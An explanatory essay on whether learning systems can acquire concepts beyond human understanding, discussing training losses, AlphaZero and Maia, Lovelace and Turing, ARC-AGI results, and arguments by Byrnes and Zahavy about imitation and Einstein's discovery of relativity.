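# Can machine learning systems learn concepts beyond human understanding?

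## What people supply to a learning system: data and a measure of success

In machine learning, programs acquire their behaviour from examples or from trial and error. No programmer writes out the steps such a program will follow, but people still choose the data it will see and the rule that will score its attempts. Some people conclude that a learning system can never go beyond human understanding, since everything it works with came from people. Others reply that this limit applies only to particular kinds of data and training methods, and that feedback from games, proofs or experiments removes it. Much of the disagreement depends on what people supply, which varies a good deal between systems.

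### Losses, rewards and verifiers

Most current systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a network learns by processing examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. People don't specify the useful features by hand. In an image network, the first layers may learn to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, because detecting them reduced the error.

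The loss is the number that measures a model's error. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so training on a huge body of text moves probability towards what people wrote. A model with no other training is called a base model. It continues a prompt as it would a document, because its loss measured only next-token prediction. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida,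 an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

Reinforcement learning needs no correct text to copy. The system makes an attempt, a reward (again a number) scores it, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. Where the goal is to please people, the reward starts from human ratings. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard recipe. People look at two outputs, y₁ and y₂, for the same prompt x and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model r, then learns to predict their choices through the formula

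P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. From then on the reward model scores the system's attempts in people's place. The point of the substitution, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, is to save the cost of asking people so often.

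In some fields, a verifier can replace the raters. A verifier is a procedure that checks an answer without having to find it, and Lambert describes training on such checks as the newest part of the recipe for language models. The rules of chess, for example, can be used to verify that a position is checkmate. Lean is a verifier for mathematics. A person or a program writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, so people still have to.

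### One chess network, trained three ways

In chess, it is easy to list what people supply, because the network design can stay the same while the data and the measure of success change. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one design both to predict human players' moves and to strengthen Leela Chess Zero, one of the best chess engines in the world. One can imagine training the same design to please a human commentator.

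Some systems learn to predict what people will do. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) replace the question "What move should be played?" with "What move will a human play?" Their program, Maia, learned to predict moves from games on the free chess site Lichess, much as a language model learns to predict tokens from text. People supplied the games and the players' ratings, but no judgement about which moves were good, so predicting a blunder correctly counts as much as predicting a good move. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a successor trained on 169 million games containing 9.1 billion positions. Strength at chess helps little with this task. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that existing engines predicted human moves poorly, although they were far stronger than the players. Even the specialised networks are often wrong. The latest version, Maia-3,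 matches the human move 57.1% of the time. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that also takes account of the clock and beats Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points on a newer test set.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, did away with the human games. Their program, AlphaZero, started from random weights and played against itself. For each position the network outputs a set of move probabilities p and a forecast v of the result. A search then runs 800 simulated continuations, guided by those outputs, and arrives at a better-informed set of move probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move. When the game ends, the rules fix the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training adjusts the weights θ so as to lower

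l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference penalises bad forecasts, the logarithmic term trains the network to choose moves more like those of the search, and the last term keeps the weights small. Training took nine hours and 44 million games. The trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish, the previous year's champion engine, and lost none.

Silver and colleagues list the chess knowledge they gave AlphaZero: the rules, an encoding of the board and moves based on those rules, a cap on the length of games, and a setting for random exploration scaled to the usual number of legal moves. They gave it no games, openings or piece values. Stockfish at that time scored positions by pawn structure, king safety, the bishop pair and other human concepts its programmers had entered by hand. AlphaZero had none of these, yet during training it began playing each of the twelve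 most popular human openings. This is decent evidence that some of what people know about chess follows from the game itself, and that a system can learn it without getting it from people.

Suppose a commentator watches pairs of games and picks the more beautiful one each time. These choices train a reward model, which then trains the game-playing system. The commentator supplies taste but no definition of beauty, which quite possibly nobody has. The nearest published work concerns chess puzzles. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes a generator trained on existing puzzles and then with reinforcement learning. Eight strong players rated the results after training, so their ratings did not provide the reward. In some respects, the generator's puzzles scored higher than puzzles composed by people. Experienced players had also selected the puzzles for a final booklet, so they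 deserve some of the credit. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025) collects three well-known experts' reviews of such a booklet and reports that even very strong players often disagree about a puzzle's creative merit. A reward model trained on one commentator's choices would therefore reflect that commentator's taste, even where other experts disagree.

### Three senses of "beyond human understanding"

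A concept is a way of grouping or describing cases that lets its holder predict, explain or act on new ones. In chess, the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, is a concept because a player who knows it can see the threat in a position that has never arisen before. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) traces a hierarchy of chess concepts from squares through threats and tactics to strategy. This definition doesn't require words or awareness, so a network can hold a concept too. Monroe and colleagues found features inside their networks that correspond to forks and pins, and others that correspond to less familiar patterns.

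A frame is the set of concepts, questions and measures that someone uses to pose a problem. AlphaZero's frame consists of the board, the pieces, the legal moves and the question of who wins. The success criterion is the rule that scores a system's outputs in training, whether a loss, a reward or a proof checker's verdict. "Frame-dependence" has no settled technical meaning. Here, a success criterion is frame-dependent if people can state and apply it only within a frame chosen beforehand. AlphaZero's criterion is frame-dependent because "+1 for checkmate" is meaningless in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same training method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The method worked for each game because people wrote in that game's rules. A prediction loss is less frame-dependent. It needs a set of symbols and a record to predict,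 but the record can be of chess games, weather or whale song.

"Beyond human understanding" can mean at least three things. The first is a new result, a correct answer that no person had, stated in concepts people already have. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1850s whether four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match, and a proof in 1976 showed that they are. The second is a new concept, one that no person had but that people could learn. Before Georg Cantor's work in the 1870s, mathematicians had no worked-out idea of one infinite collection being larger than another, and undergraduates now learn it in a lecture or two. The third is an ungraspable concept, one that no person could learn, however good the teaching.

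It is hard to give an example of a concept that humans can't understand, because explaining it would show that they can. Something people have so far failed to learn may not be an example either, because the teaching may have been bad. Chess endgame tablebases come close. Programmers have computed the best move in every position with up to six pieces and in some with seven, and no player could memorise them all. But each entry is an ordinary chess move, the method of computing the tables is easy to describe, and anyone with patience can play a winning line through to the end. A better candidate would be a shortcut that let a network predict the entries but that people could not be taught. The evidence for that would have to be indirect, consisting of a system that reliably succeeds and a long run of failures to teach people how.

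### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The dispute dates back to at least 1843, when Ada Lovelace warned in *Notes by the Translator* against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

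She denied only that the Engine had any power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths", which is a narrower claim than the famous phrase suggests. She expected it to evaluate formulas that nobody had ever worked out. She also expected it to eliminate calculating errors, and mentioned about 295 coefficients for disturbances in the Moon's motion, of which only 101 agreed exactly between the astronomers who had calculated them. She granted, too, that people who recast mathematics for the machine would see its subjects in new ways.

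*Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) traces how Lovelace's remark came back into circulation. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had objected to the phrase "electronic brain" since 1946, quoted her in a 1949 book. The mathematician Alan Turing responded in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He answered the charge that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. He also said that machines often surprised him, and he attributed the view that they can't to the false assumption that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. AlphaZero supports his point, because what it learned about good play follows from the rules of chess, which people had known for centuries without knowing everything that followed from them.

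In his longer answer, Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it partly by rewards and punishments. A reward would make the events that led up to it more likely to recur, which is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. He thought the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. This weakens Lovelace's remark, since people can order the training without knowing how to order the result. But he also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy "the teacher (or some other criterion)", and somebody still has to choose that criterion.

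In *Taking Turing by surprise*, Delacroix (2018) argues that Turing's reply about surprise is too quick. She distinguishes events that surprise people only because nobody predicted them from events that make people reconsider how they understand the world. Turing's own example, a hasty guess about a voltage, is of the first kind. Her distinction differs from the one between new results and new concepts, because a new result alone can change how people understand the world. But her warning also applies to concepts, since a machine can give answers that nobody expected without having any concept that people lack.

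Another of Turing's critics, the Manchester chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, was concerned with what people could write down, whereas Lovelace had been concerned with what they already knew. According to Gonçalves, Polanyi dismissed chess as a test of machine intelligence because people can specify its rules, and held that a machine can perform any art to the extent that people can specify the rules of that art.

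### The data argument and the criterion argument

The modern claim contains two arguments that roughly follow those two complaints. The data argument is that a system trained on what people produced can only repeat or recombine it. The criterion argument is that a system trained on a human-chosen success criterion cannot go beyond the terms in which people stated that criterion. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong, but they are easy to confuse because many systems take both their data and their criterion from people. The commentator's network takes both in a single step, since each rating is a piece of data and also helps to determine the score.

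Only the criterion argument applies to AlphaZero, because the program saw no human games that it could repeat. Its training still scores everything by win, draw or loss, and no amount of further play will teach it whether stalemate ought to count as a draw. A defender of the criterion argument can therefore accept that AlphaZero's moves are superhuman and still hold that the network has only concepts of winning at chess. Even if that is right, a concept can be confined to chess and still be new to every chess player.

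In the reverse case, the network design and the prediction task stay the same and only the record changes. Maia-3 learned to predict moves that people had made. For Leela, Monroe and colleagues trained the same design to predict the moves that an engine's search had favoured in games against itself. Leela gained more than 100 Elo rating points and later beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments, so learning to predict a record did not limit it to human chess. If Maia-3 cannot rise above the players it learned from, their games are the likely cause, and the data argument would be right in this case. The criterion argument could not explain the difference, because both networks learned by prediction and both stay within chess.

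A superhuman engine trained by self-play therefore does not refute the data argument, which covers only systems that learned from human work. A counterexample would have to learn from people and then go beyond them. Refuting the criterion argument would require a system whose concepts go beyond its own criterion. Winning more chess games is not evidence that an engine has such concepts.

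## The argument that a system trained on human work can only repeat it

People who make the data argument rarely set it out step by step. Written as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Everything a trained system produces comes from its training data or from chance.
2. The data contain only what people have already produced.
3. Whatever the system takes from the data is therefore a repetition of human work or a recombination of its parts.
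4. What comes from chance is almost always worthless, and the system cannot pick out the exceptions.
5. So everything of value that the system produces repeats or recombines human work.

The conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4. The weak point is the "therefore" in premise 3, because, as Turing pointed out, people don't see everything that follows from what they know. A system that applied the methods in a geometry textbook to its axioms could reach theorems that are not in the book. A model can also outperform the people it learned from, for instance by averaging out their separate mistakes. A defender can call all of this recombination, but in that broad sense *On the Origin of Species* only recombined the 26 letters of the alphabet, and it still contained new ideas. Premise 3 matters only if the recombined parts are as large as whole ideas, and the defender then has to show that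 recombining ideas never produces a new one.

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, which help to clarify what a sceptic denies. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within the rules of an established style or theory, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can think something the old ones excluded. One of her examples is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring, when chemists had pictured such molecules as open chains. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) describes a similar ranking for AI, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave in a 2023 talk: interpolation, extrapolation and invention.

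Transformation produces a new concept, but exploration can too. A new kind of plan in chess would be an example. Sceptics rule out different kinds of creativity, and those who rule out the least are the hardest to refute.

### Popularity and random guessing

Davies rules out all three in *Why AI Cannot Innovate*. He says that a model asked what to do about being cold searches a vast amount of text for sentences like "If you're cold you should", counts which words came next and returns some of the most frequent. It can therefore offer only what is already popular. If it ignored popularity, it would have to choose words at random. Like the monkey at a typewriter, it would eventually produce *Macbeth*, but it could never find the play among trillions of pages of gibberish. In his view, the model couldn't even find a good combination of old ideas, because it couldn't tell good combinations from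 bad ones.

A trained language model computes its predictions from learned weights. The argument would hold if the model could only look up human text or count which words usually come next, but counting is useless for all but the shortest prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens of text. Almost any prompt of a few sentences is new, so the count of what came next is zero. To reduce its loss, the network has to learn features that new prompts share with old ones. It also doesn't simply favour the continuation that is most common overall. People usually write 8 after "7 + 1 =", but a model that has learned how base 8 works will continue "in base 8, 7 + 1 =" with 10.

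Davies makes a better point when he argues that an innovator must discard nearly everything that could be tried. He cites the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called the forming of explanatory hypotheses abduction and thought that the human mind leans towards useful theories. Peirce was struck that a physicist with a puzzling observation could choose among trillions of hypotheses, yet would come close to the right one within a dozen guesses. He suspected that the mind had this knack because it had developed under the same laws of nature that it was guessing about. Davies concludes that computers must lack it, since programs are theories people have thought up and nobody has a theory of how to sift hypotheses. Peirce's own explanation counts against this, because evolution produced the knack without anyone having such a theory, and training might do the same for a network.

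One reader replied to Davies that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had identified good moves among countless useless ones. A Go position typically has a couple of hundred legal moves. The program's network narrowed them to a few candidates, and a search then followed those several moves ahead. AlphaGo is a better counterexample here than AlphaZero because it first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. The reply refutes Davies's claim that computers have no third alternative. It does not show whether prediction alone would have been enough, because the self-play also drew on the rules of Go.

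AlphaGo doesn't refute a narrower version of the dilemma. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, applies an old joke about research papers to generative models: the good parts aren't new and the new parts aren't good. He thinks discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. An ordinary generative model supplies variation, but without evaluation it can produce a good new idea and fail to retain it. The evaluation can come from a person choosing the best of several images, or from a checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs. Sutton credits AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code with "true creativity and true discovery" because each has such a check. His criticism applies only to models that don't evaluate their output as they run.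 He would be wrong if such a model produced ideas that were both new and good more often than expected by chance.

### Words without meanings

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known phrase in this dispute, "stochastic parrot". The paper described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words it has observed, based on how words tend to combine and without reference to meaning. Most of the paper was about the problems with ever-larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from the web.

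Bender and Koller made the underlying argument a year earlier in *Climbing towards NLU*, with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes the place of one islander, managing small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. In Boden's terms, it doesn't reach even combinational creativity, because it combines words but not ideas.

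Even if training on text alone gives no access to meaning, a system trained that way could still have new concepts. A concept, as defined here, doesn't need a link to things outside the text and only has to work on new cases. AlphaZero has never seen a wooden rook, but whatever concepts of good play it has still win games. A critic therefore needs to show a failure on new cases, and the octopus story includes only a prediction that a system trained on text should break down when it meets a problem for which the text held no recipe. That was a reasonable expectation in 2021. Developers now also train models on images and on the results of running code, which weakens the premise that the models learn from text alone. Even Byrnes (2026), who doubts that language models can get far beyond their data, rejects the parrot label in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence)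 and credits them with deep and wide knowledge.

### Stored programs

The AI researcher François Chollet had already built a test for this kind of breakdown. Each puzzle in his 2019 ARC-AGI benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with each pair showing a grid before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers help little.

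In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post from the foundation that runs the benchmark, Chollet described a language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human text. Given a prompt, the model fetches a program that fits and applies it, a process he called "memorize, fetch, apply". He wrote that such a model could reach any level of skill with the right training data, but couldn't adapt to a task that no stored program fitted, because it couldn't combine its programs into a new one. GPT-3 had scored 0 on the benchmark's puzzles and GPT-4o 5%, while brute-force search through simple programs had reached up to 50% years earlier.

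The post in which Chollet gave this account also reported a result that contradicted it. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on such tasks, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. A model that only fetched and applied what it had learned would have failed. Chollet wrote that o3 could recombine knowledge while working on a task, which older models could not. He guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged them, and he noted that it still relied on examples of reasoning that human experts had labelled. OpenAI had also trained it on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, which may account for part of the score.

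In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) argued that large-scale pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization". ARC-AGI-3, a later test from the foundation, puts the player into small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

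*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the higher score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. That seems too harsh, because the second setup helped Astra keep track of its own work but gave it no hints about the games, and even the lower score is more than a hundred times GPT-5.5's. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%.

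Astra's notes are the more telling evidence. As it played, it made up a shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. One line gave the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It is hard to see how a machine that could only fetch stored programs would do this. Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and brought forward his forecast for human-level AI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, agreed that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings and said the key question is how robust that ability is.

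The stored-programs account is therefore refuted for systems like these. But OpenAI gave them a good deal of training beyond text prediction, so the scores are little evidence about base models. They are also little evidence about new concepts, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and people can solve all of them using basic notions that ordinary people share. Astra combined and explored, in Boden's sense, but the test did not require transformation.

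### A concept missing from the data

Unlike the earlier sceptics, the writer Andy Masley accepts that AI can create new knowledge, but he doubts that it can create new concepts. He asked Claude how many slices of avocado toast from Washington restaurants would cost as much as renovating the city's Union Station, and got a sourced estimate of roughly half a billion. He counts this as new knowledge because the belief was justified and apparently true, and he doubts that anyone had held it before, though a couple of web searches could also have produced it. He suspects that people who say AI can't create new knowledge really mean new concepts. Training rewarded the models for keeping to human concepts and punished them for straying, and he finds it hard to imagine one inventing negative numbers if nothing in its data had ever implied that they exist.

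He doubts that a system trained on human work can achieve transformation, which means forming a new concept by dropping an existing rule. For example, people who know only the counting numbers have a rule that 5 cannot be subtracted from 3, and dropping that rule introduces negative numbers.

However, the loss scores a model's predictions and puts no penalty on the concepts it uses to reach them. For example, a model could be trained on the account books of merchants who write only "has 3" or "owes 5". A good way to predict their balances is to track one quantity that can fall below zero, even if no merchant ever wrote down a negative number, so training could favour that concept. But the model would have no training incentive to state the concept. It would still write "has" and "owes" as the merchants did, and people might never find out what it had learned.

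A reader of Masley's post replied that people may not invent concepts from nothing either. Einstein built on earlier ideas, and so did the people who developed negative numbers. Negative numbers developed bit by bit, and their origins before they first appeared in Chinese texts are unclear. Chinese mathematicians were using rods of two colours to calculate with them about two thousand years ago. Some centuries later, Diophantus of Alexandria still dismissed an equation equivalent to 4x + 20 = 4, whose solution is negative, as absurd.

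This history makes Masley's condition hard to apply. Debts, staircases that lead below ground and subtraction all hint at negative numbers. If such hints count, no human inventor met the condition, and it can't separate people from machines. If they don't count, researchers could test the claim by training a model only on texts that predate a concept and then giving it problems that require that concept. A model that had read nothing later than Diophantus would refute the claim if it accepted −4 as the answer and worked out how to calculate with such numbers. Too little Greek mathematics survives to train a language model, so a real test would need a later cut-off date and a more recent concept. The researchers would also have to remove later editors' notes from the training texts. A failure would be weaker evidence than a success, because a larger model might still succeed.

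### The sealed data centre

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, asks whether language models could keep inventing concepts on their own; a single one would not be enough for him. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, or, in another version, billions of them in a data centre, with no people and no new human data. People in 30,000 BC had much the same brains as people today, and humans went on to build science, industry and everything else without being given training data. Byrnes thinks existing language models could not do anything comparable.

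Byrnes considers two places where new ideas could be stored, the context window (the text a model can take in at once) and the weights. He expects the context window to fail because models struggle with many interlocking ideas that their weights have not prepared them for. He compares it to asking capable adults from a century before linear algebra to invent the subject in relay, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. However good the notes were, nobody would have time to understand matrices, rank and eigenvectors well enough to add to them. If the weights are updated instead, something must decide which ideas to keep, and errors will compound if that decision rests on the models' own judgments. Choosing reliably requires an objective against which ideas can be tested, and a system that learns from such an objective is no longer just imitating people.

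Byrnes can accept that models trained by imitation could produce any number of new combinations and discoveries, and perhaps even an occasional transformation, but he denies that they could produce an open-ended series of transformations, each building on the last.

One commenter objected that a perfect imitator of people would invent writing, because people did, so Byrnes must be describing a poor imitator. Byrnes replied with an example in which a thousand people keep diaries while spending a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. He thinks a model trained on the diaries would learn category theory and all the beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a new subject well enough to found one. He gives no measurements to support this prediction about how far models generalise.

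If errors do compound without an outside check, Byrnes's argument holds for pure imitation. People had such a check throughout their history, since boats sank and crops failed whatever anyone believed about them. But the argument does not support the larger claim that learning systems can never pass human understanding. Byrnes expects AI to pass it once it learns by pursuing objectives, and his post warns of the dangers.

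He has also offered a rule of thumb for recognising a real departure from the training data. A finding doesn't count if a reader can understand it at once, while linear algebra would count because it takes days or weeks to absorb. The rule excludes the avocado toast, but it is too strict because it would also exclude Darwin's theory of natural selection, which fits in a paragraph and led the biologist T. H. Huxley to remark, "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!"

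Nobody can run the experiment for thousands of years, but running it for a few months could be informative. Researchers could cut a group of models off from new human data, let them update their own weights, and see whether they develop a field of interlocking concepts that experts need weeks to learn, then a second field built on the first. If progress slowed as the models moved away from human text, that would support Byrnes. Success would refute him only if the updates relied on the models' own judgement, because he already accepts that a system could develop such fields if it had an objective to test its ideas against.

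## The argument that human measures of success limit what can be learned

Byrnes thinks a system must test its ideas against some objective to go far beyond its data. According to the criterion argument, people have to state that objective using concepts they already have, and training then keeps whatever raises the score. Once a system scores about as well as those concepts allow, training has little left to improve. The system will then reach a better set of concepts only by luck, and training may discard them if they don't raise the score.

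This argument is hard to test in chess because nobody wants to replace checkmate with a better goal. Physics is a better test because physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times, at least once when the old concepts still predicted nearly everything correctly.

### Einstein's jump

Zahavy (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

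Zahavy borrows Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce explained with a bag of beans. Someone who knows that all the beans in a bag are white and concludes that a handful from it is white is using deduction, the only one of the three that guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. Someone who draws several white handfuls and concludes that the whole bag is white is using induction. Someone who finds white beans on a table, sees a bag of white beans nearby and guesses that they came from it is using abduction, which proposes a cause, or sometimes a new rule, to explain a surprising fact. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction, because training fits patterns to data, and are quickly mastering deduction, as their success with formal proofs suggests. He thinks they have no mechanism for abduction.

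Einstein drew a diagram of scientific discovery in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A curved line shows the leap, which Zahavy calls the jump, from sense experience to the axioms of a theory. The physicist then uses logic to derive consequences from the axioms and checks these against experience. Einstein thought that logic could connect concepts but could not produce them from experience, so the leap had to come from something other than logic.

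Einstein made such a jump in 1907, when he realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. A physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space would likewise see dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Newton's physics already included the fact behind this principle, which is that a body's inertial mass always equals its gravitational mass. Inertial mass determines how hard a body is to accelerate, and gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it. Because they are equal, heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. Newton had confirmed that the two masses are equal to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later did so to one part in a billion.

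Physicists put the equality of inertial and gravitational mass into their equations and got the right predictions, so a learner scored on predictions would have had nothing to correct. Einstein thought the equality needed an explanation. This example is probably the best part of Zahavy's case, because it shows that a theory can leave a coincidence unexplained without making any prediction errors.

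Einstein spent years looking for equations that fitted his principles, partly with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. By 1913 they had nearly the right equations, but they rejected them after wrongly concluding that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The mistake set them back two years. Zahavy finds it plausible that a current language model, given Einstein's assumptions, could derive the equations and eliminate errors of this kind. He thinks it might even identify the conflict between the constant speed of light in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and Newton's absolute time, but that it still couldn't choose the principles that resolve the conflict.

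### What a loss function would make of Mercury

According to Zahavy, the Newtonian loss would have been "near-zero", leaving an optimiser no gradient, or direction of improvement, towards a new theory of space and time. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit. The orbit's closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, moves around the Sun by about 575 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for 532 of these, but nobody could explain the remaining 43.

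Whether 43 arcseconds is nearly zero depends on how people set up the loss. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times a century, a total of 538 million arcseconds. The error is 8 parts in 100 million of that, so it would barely change a loss based on the planet's raw position. But a physicist would compare the error with the uncertainty of the measurements. If astronomers knew the advance to within 2 arcseconds, the usual loss, which is half the square of the error in units of the uncertainty, would be ½ × (43/2)² ≈ 231. An accurate theory would typically score below 1 or 2. A well-designed loss would therefore have strongly favored some correction to Newton, and several corrections were available.

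| Theory | Extra advance per century | Loss | Numbers fitted to Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0″ | 231 | none |
| Newton with a slightly different exponent | 43″ | about 0 | one |
| Newton with the planet Vulcan | 43″ | about 0 | at least two |
| General relativity | 43″ | about 0 | none |

In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent in 1894. If the exponent is 2 + δ, a nearly circular orbit turns by about πδ radians per revolution. Mercury's unexplained advance is 0.104 arcseconds per revolution, which requires an exponent of 2.00000016.

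Urbain Le Verrier, who had already predicted Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, came up with the idea of Vulcan. In 1859 he proposed that undiscovered matter inside Mercury's orbit was pulling on Mercury. The pull could come from a body somewhat heavier than Mercury at half its distance from the Sun, or from an even heavier one closer in.

In general relativity, the extra advance per revolution is

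6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the ellipse and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury, a is 57.9 million kilometres and e is 0.206. The formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 revolutions make 43. Einstein had no number he could adjust to get this result.

Mercury's orbit alone is not enough to distinguish the last three theories. An optimiser that started from Newton's formula would probably find Hall's correction first, because it requires only a small change to a number already in the formula. No series of small adjustments turns that formula into a theory of curved space. This reasoning supports the criterion argument better than Zahavy's claim that the loss was near zero, because it holds even when the loss is large.

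Other observations did distinguish between the theories. Hall's exponent would also rotate the Moon's orbit, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled it out in 1903. Astronomers looked for Vulcan during eclipses and didn't find it. General relativity predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, and British expeditions confirmed this in 1919. Any loss that covered all these observations would have favoured Einstein's theory, but nobody had the starlight measurements when he was working on it.

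Mercury's anomaly also mattered more to Einstein than Zahavy allows. In December 1907 Einstein told Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain it with a new theory of gravity. His 1913 theory gave only 18 of the 43 arcseconds, and Zahavy himself counts this failure among the evidence that led Einstein to abandon that theory. The anomaly helped Einstein reject a wrong theory and recognise the right one, although it did not lead him to the equivalence principle. A loss function could likewise help a machine reject wrong theories and recognise right ones.

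Special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of 1905, is harder to justify by prediction alone. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried and failed in 1887 to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shorten by just enough to hide the effect. In its finished form, Lorentz's theory makes the same predictions as special relativity, so no observation can favour one over the other. Physicists preferred Einstein's theory largely because it was simpler and needed no ether, but a learner scored only on predictions would have no reason to prefer it.

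### What people settle before training starts

People do more than choose the standard of success before a machine starts learning. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls a model's reliance on such human choices "anthropogenic debt". He lists seventeen human contributions to a language model, including the training data, the division of words into tokens, the training task, the selection of problems and the measures of progress. By his count, the machine contributes only the adjustment of parameters. He compares the model to a runner who drives to within a few feet of the end of a marathon and then walks across the line.

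The length of the list proves little. The number of layers in a network doesn't restrict it to human concepts, just as the number of neurons in a child's brain doesn't restrict the child to its parents' concepts. The criterion argument depends on people choosing the task, the problems and the measures.

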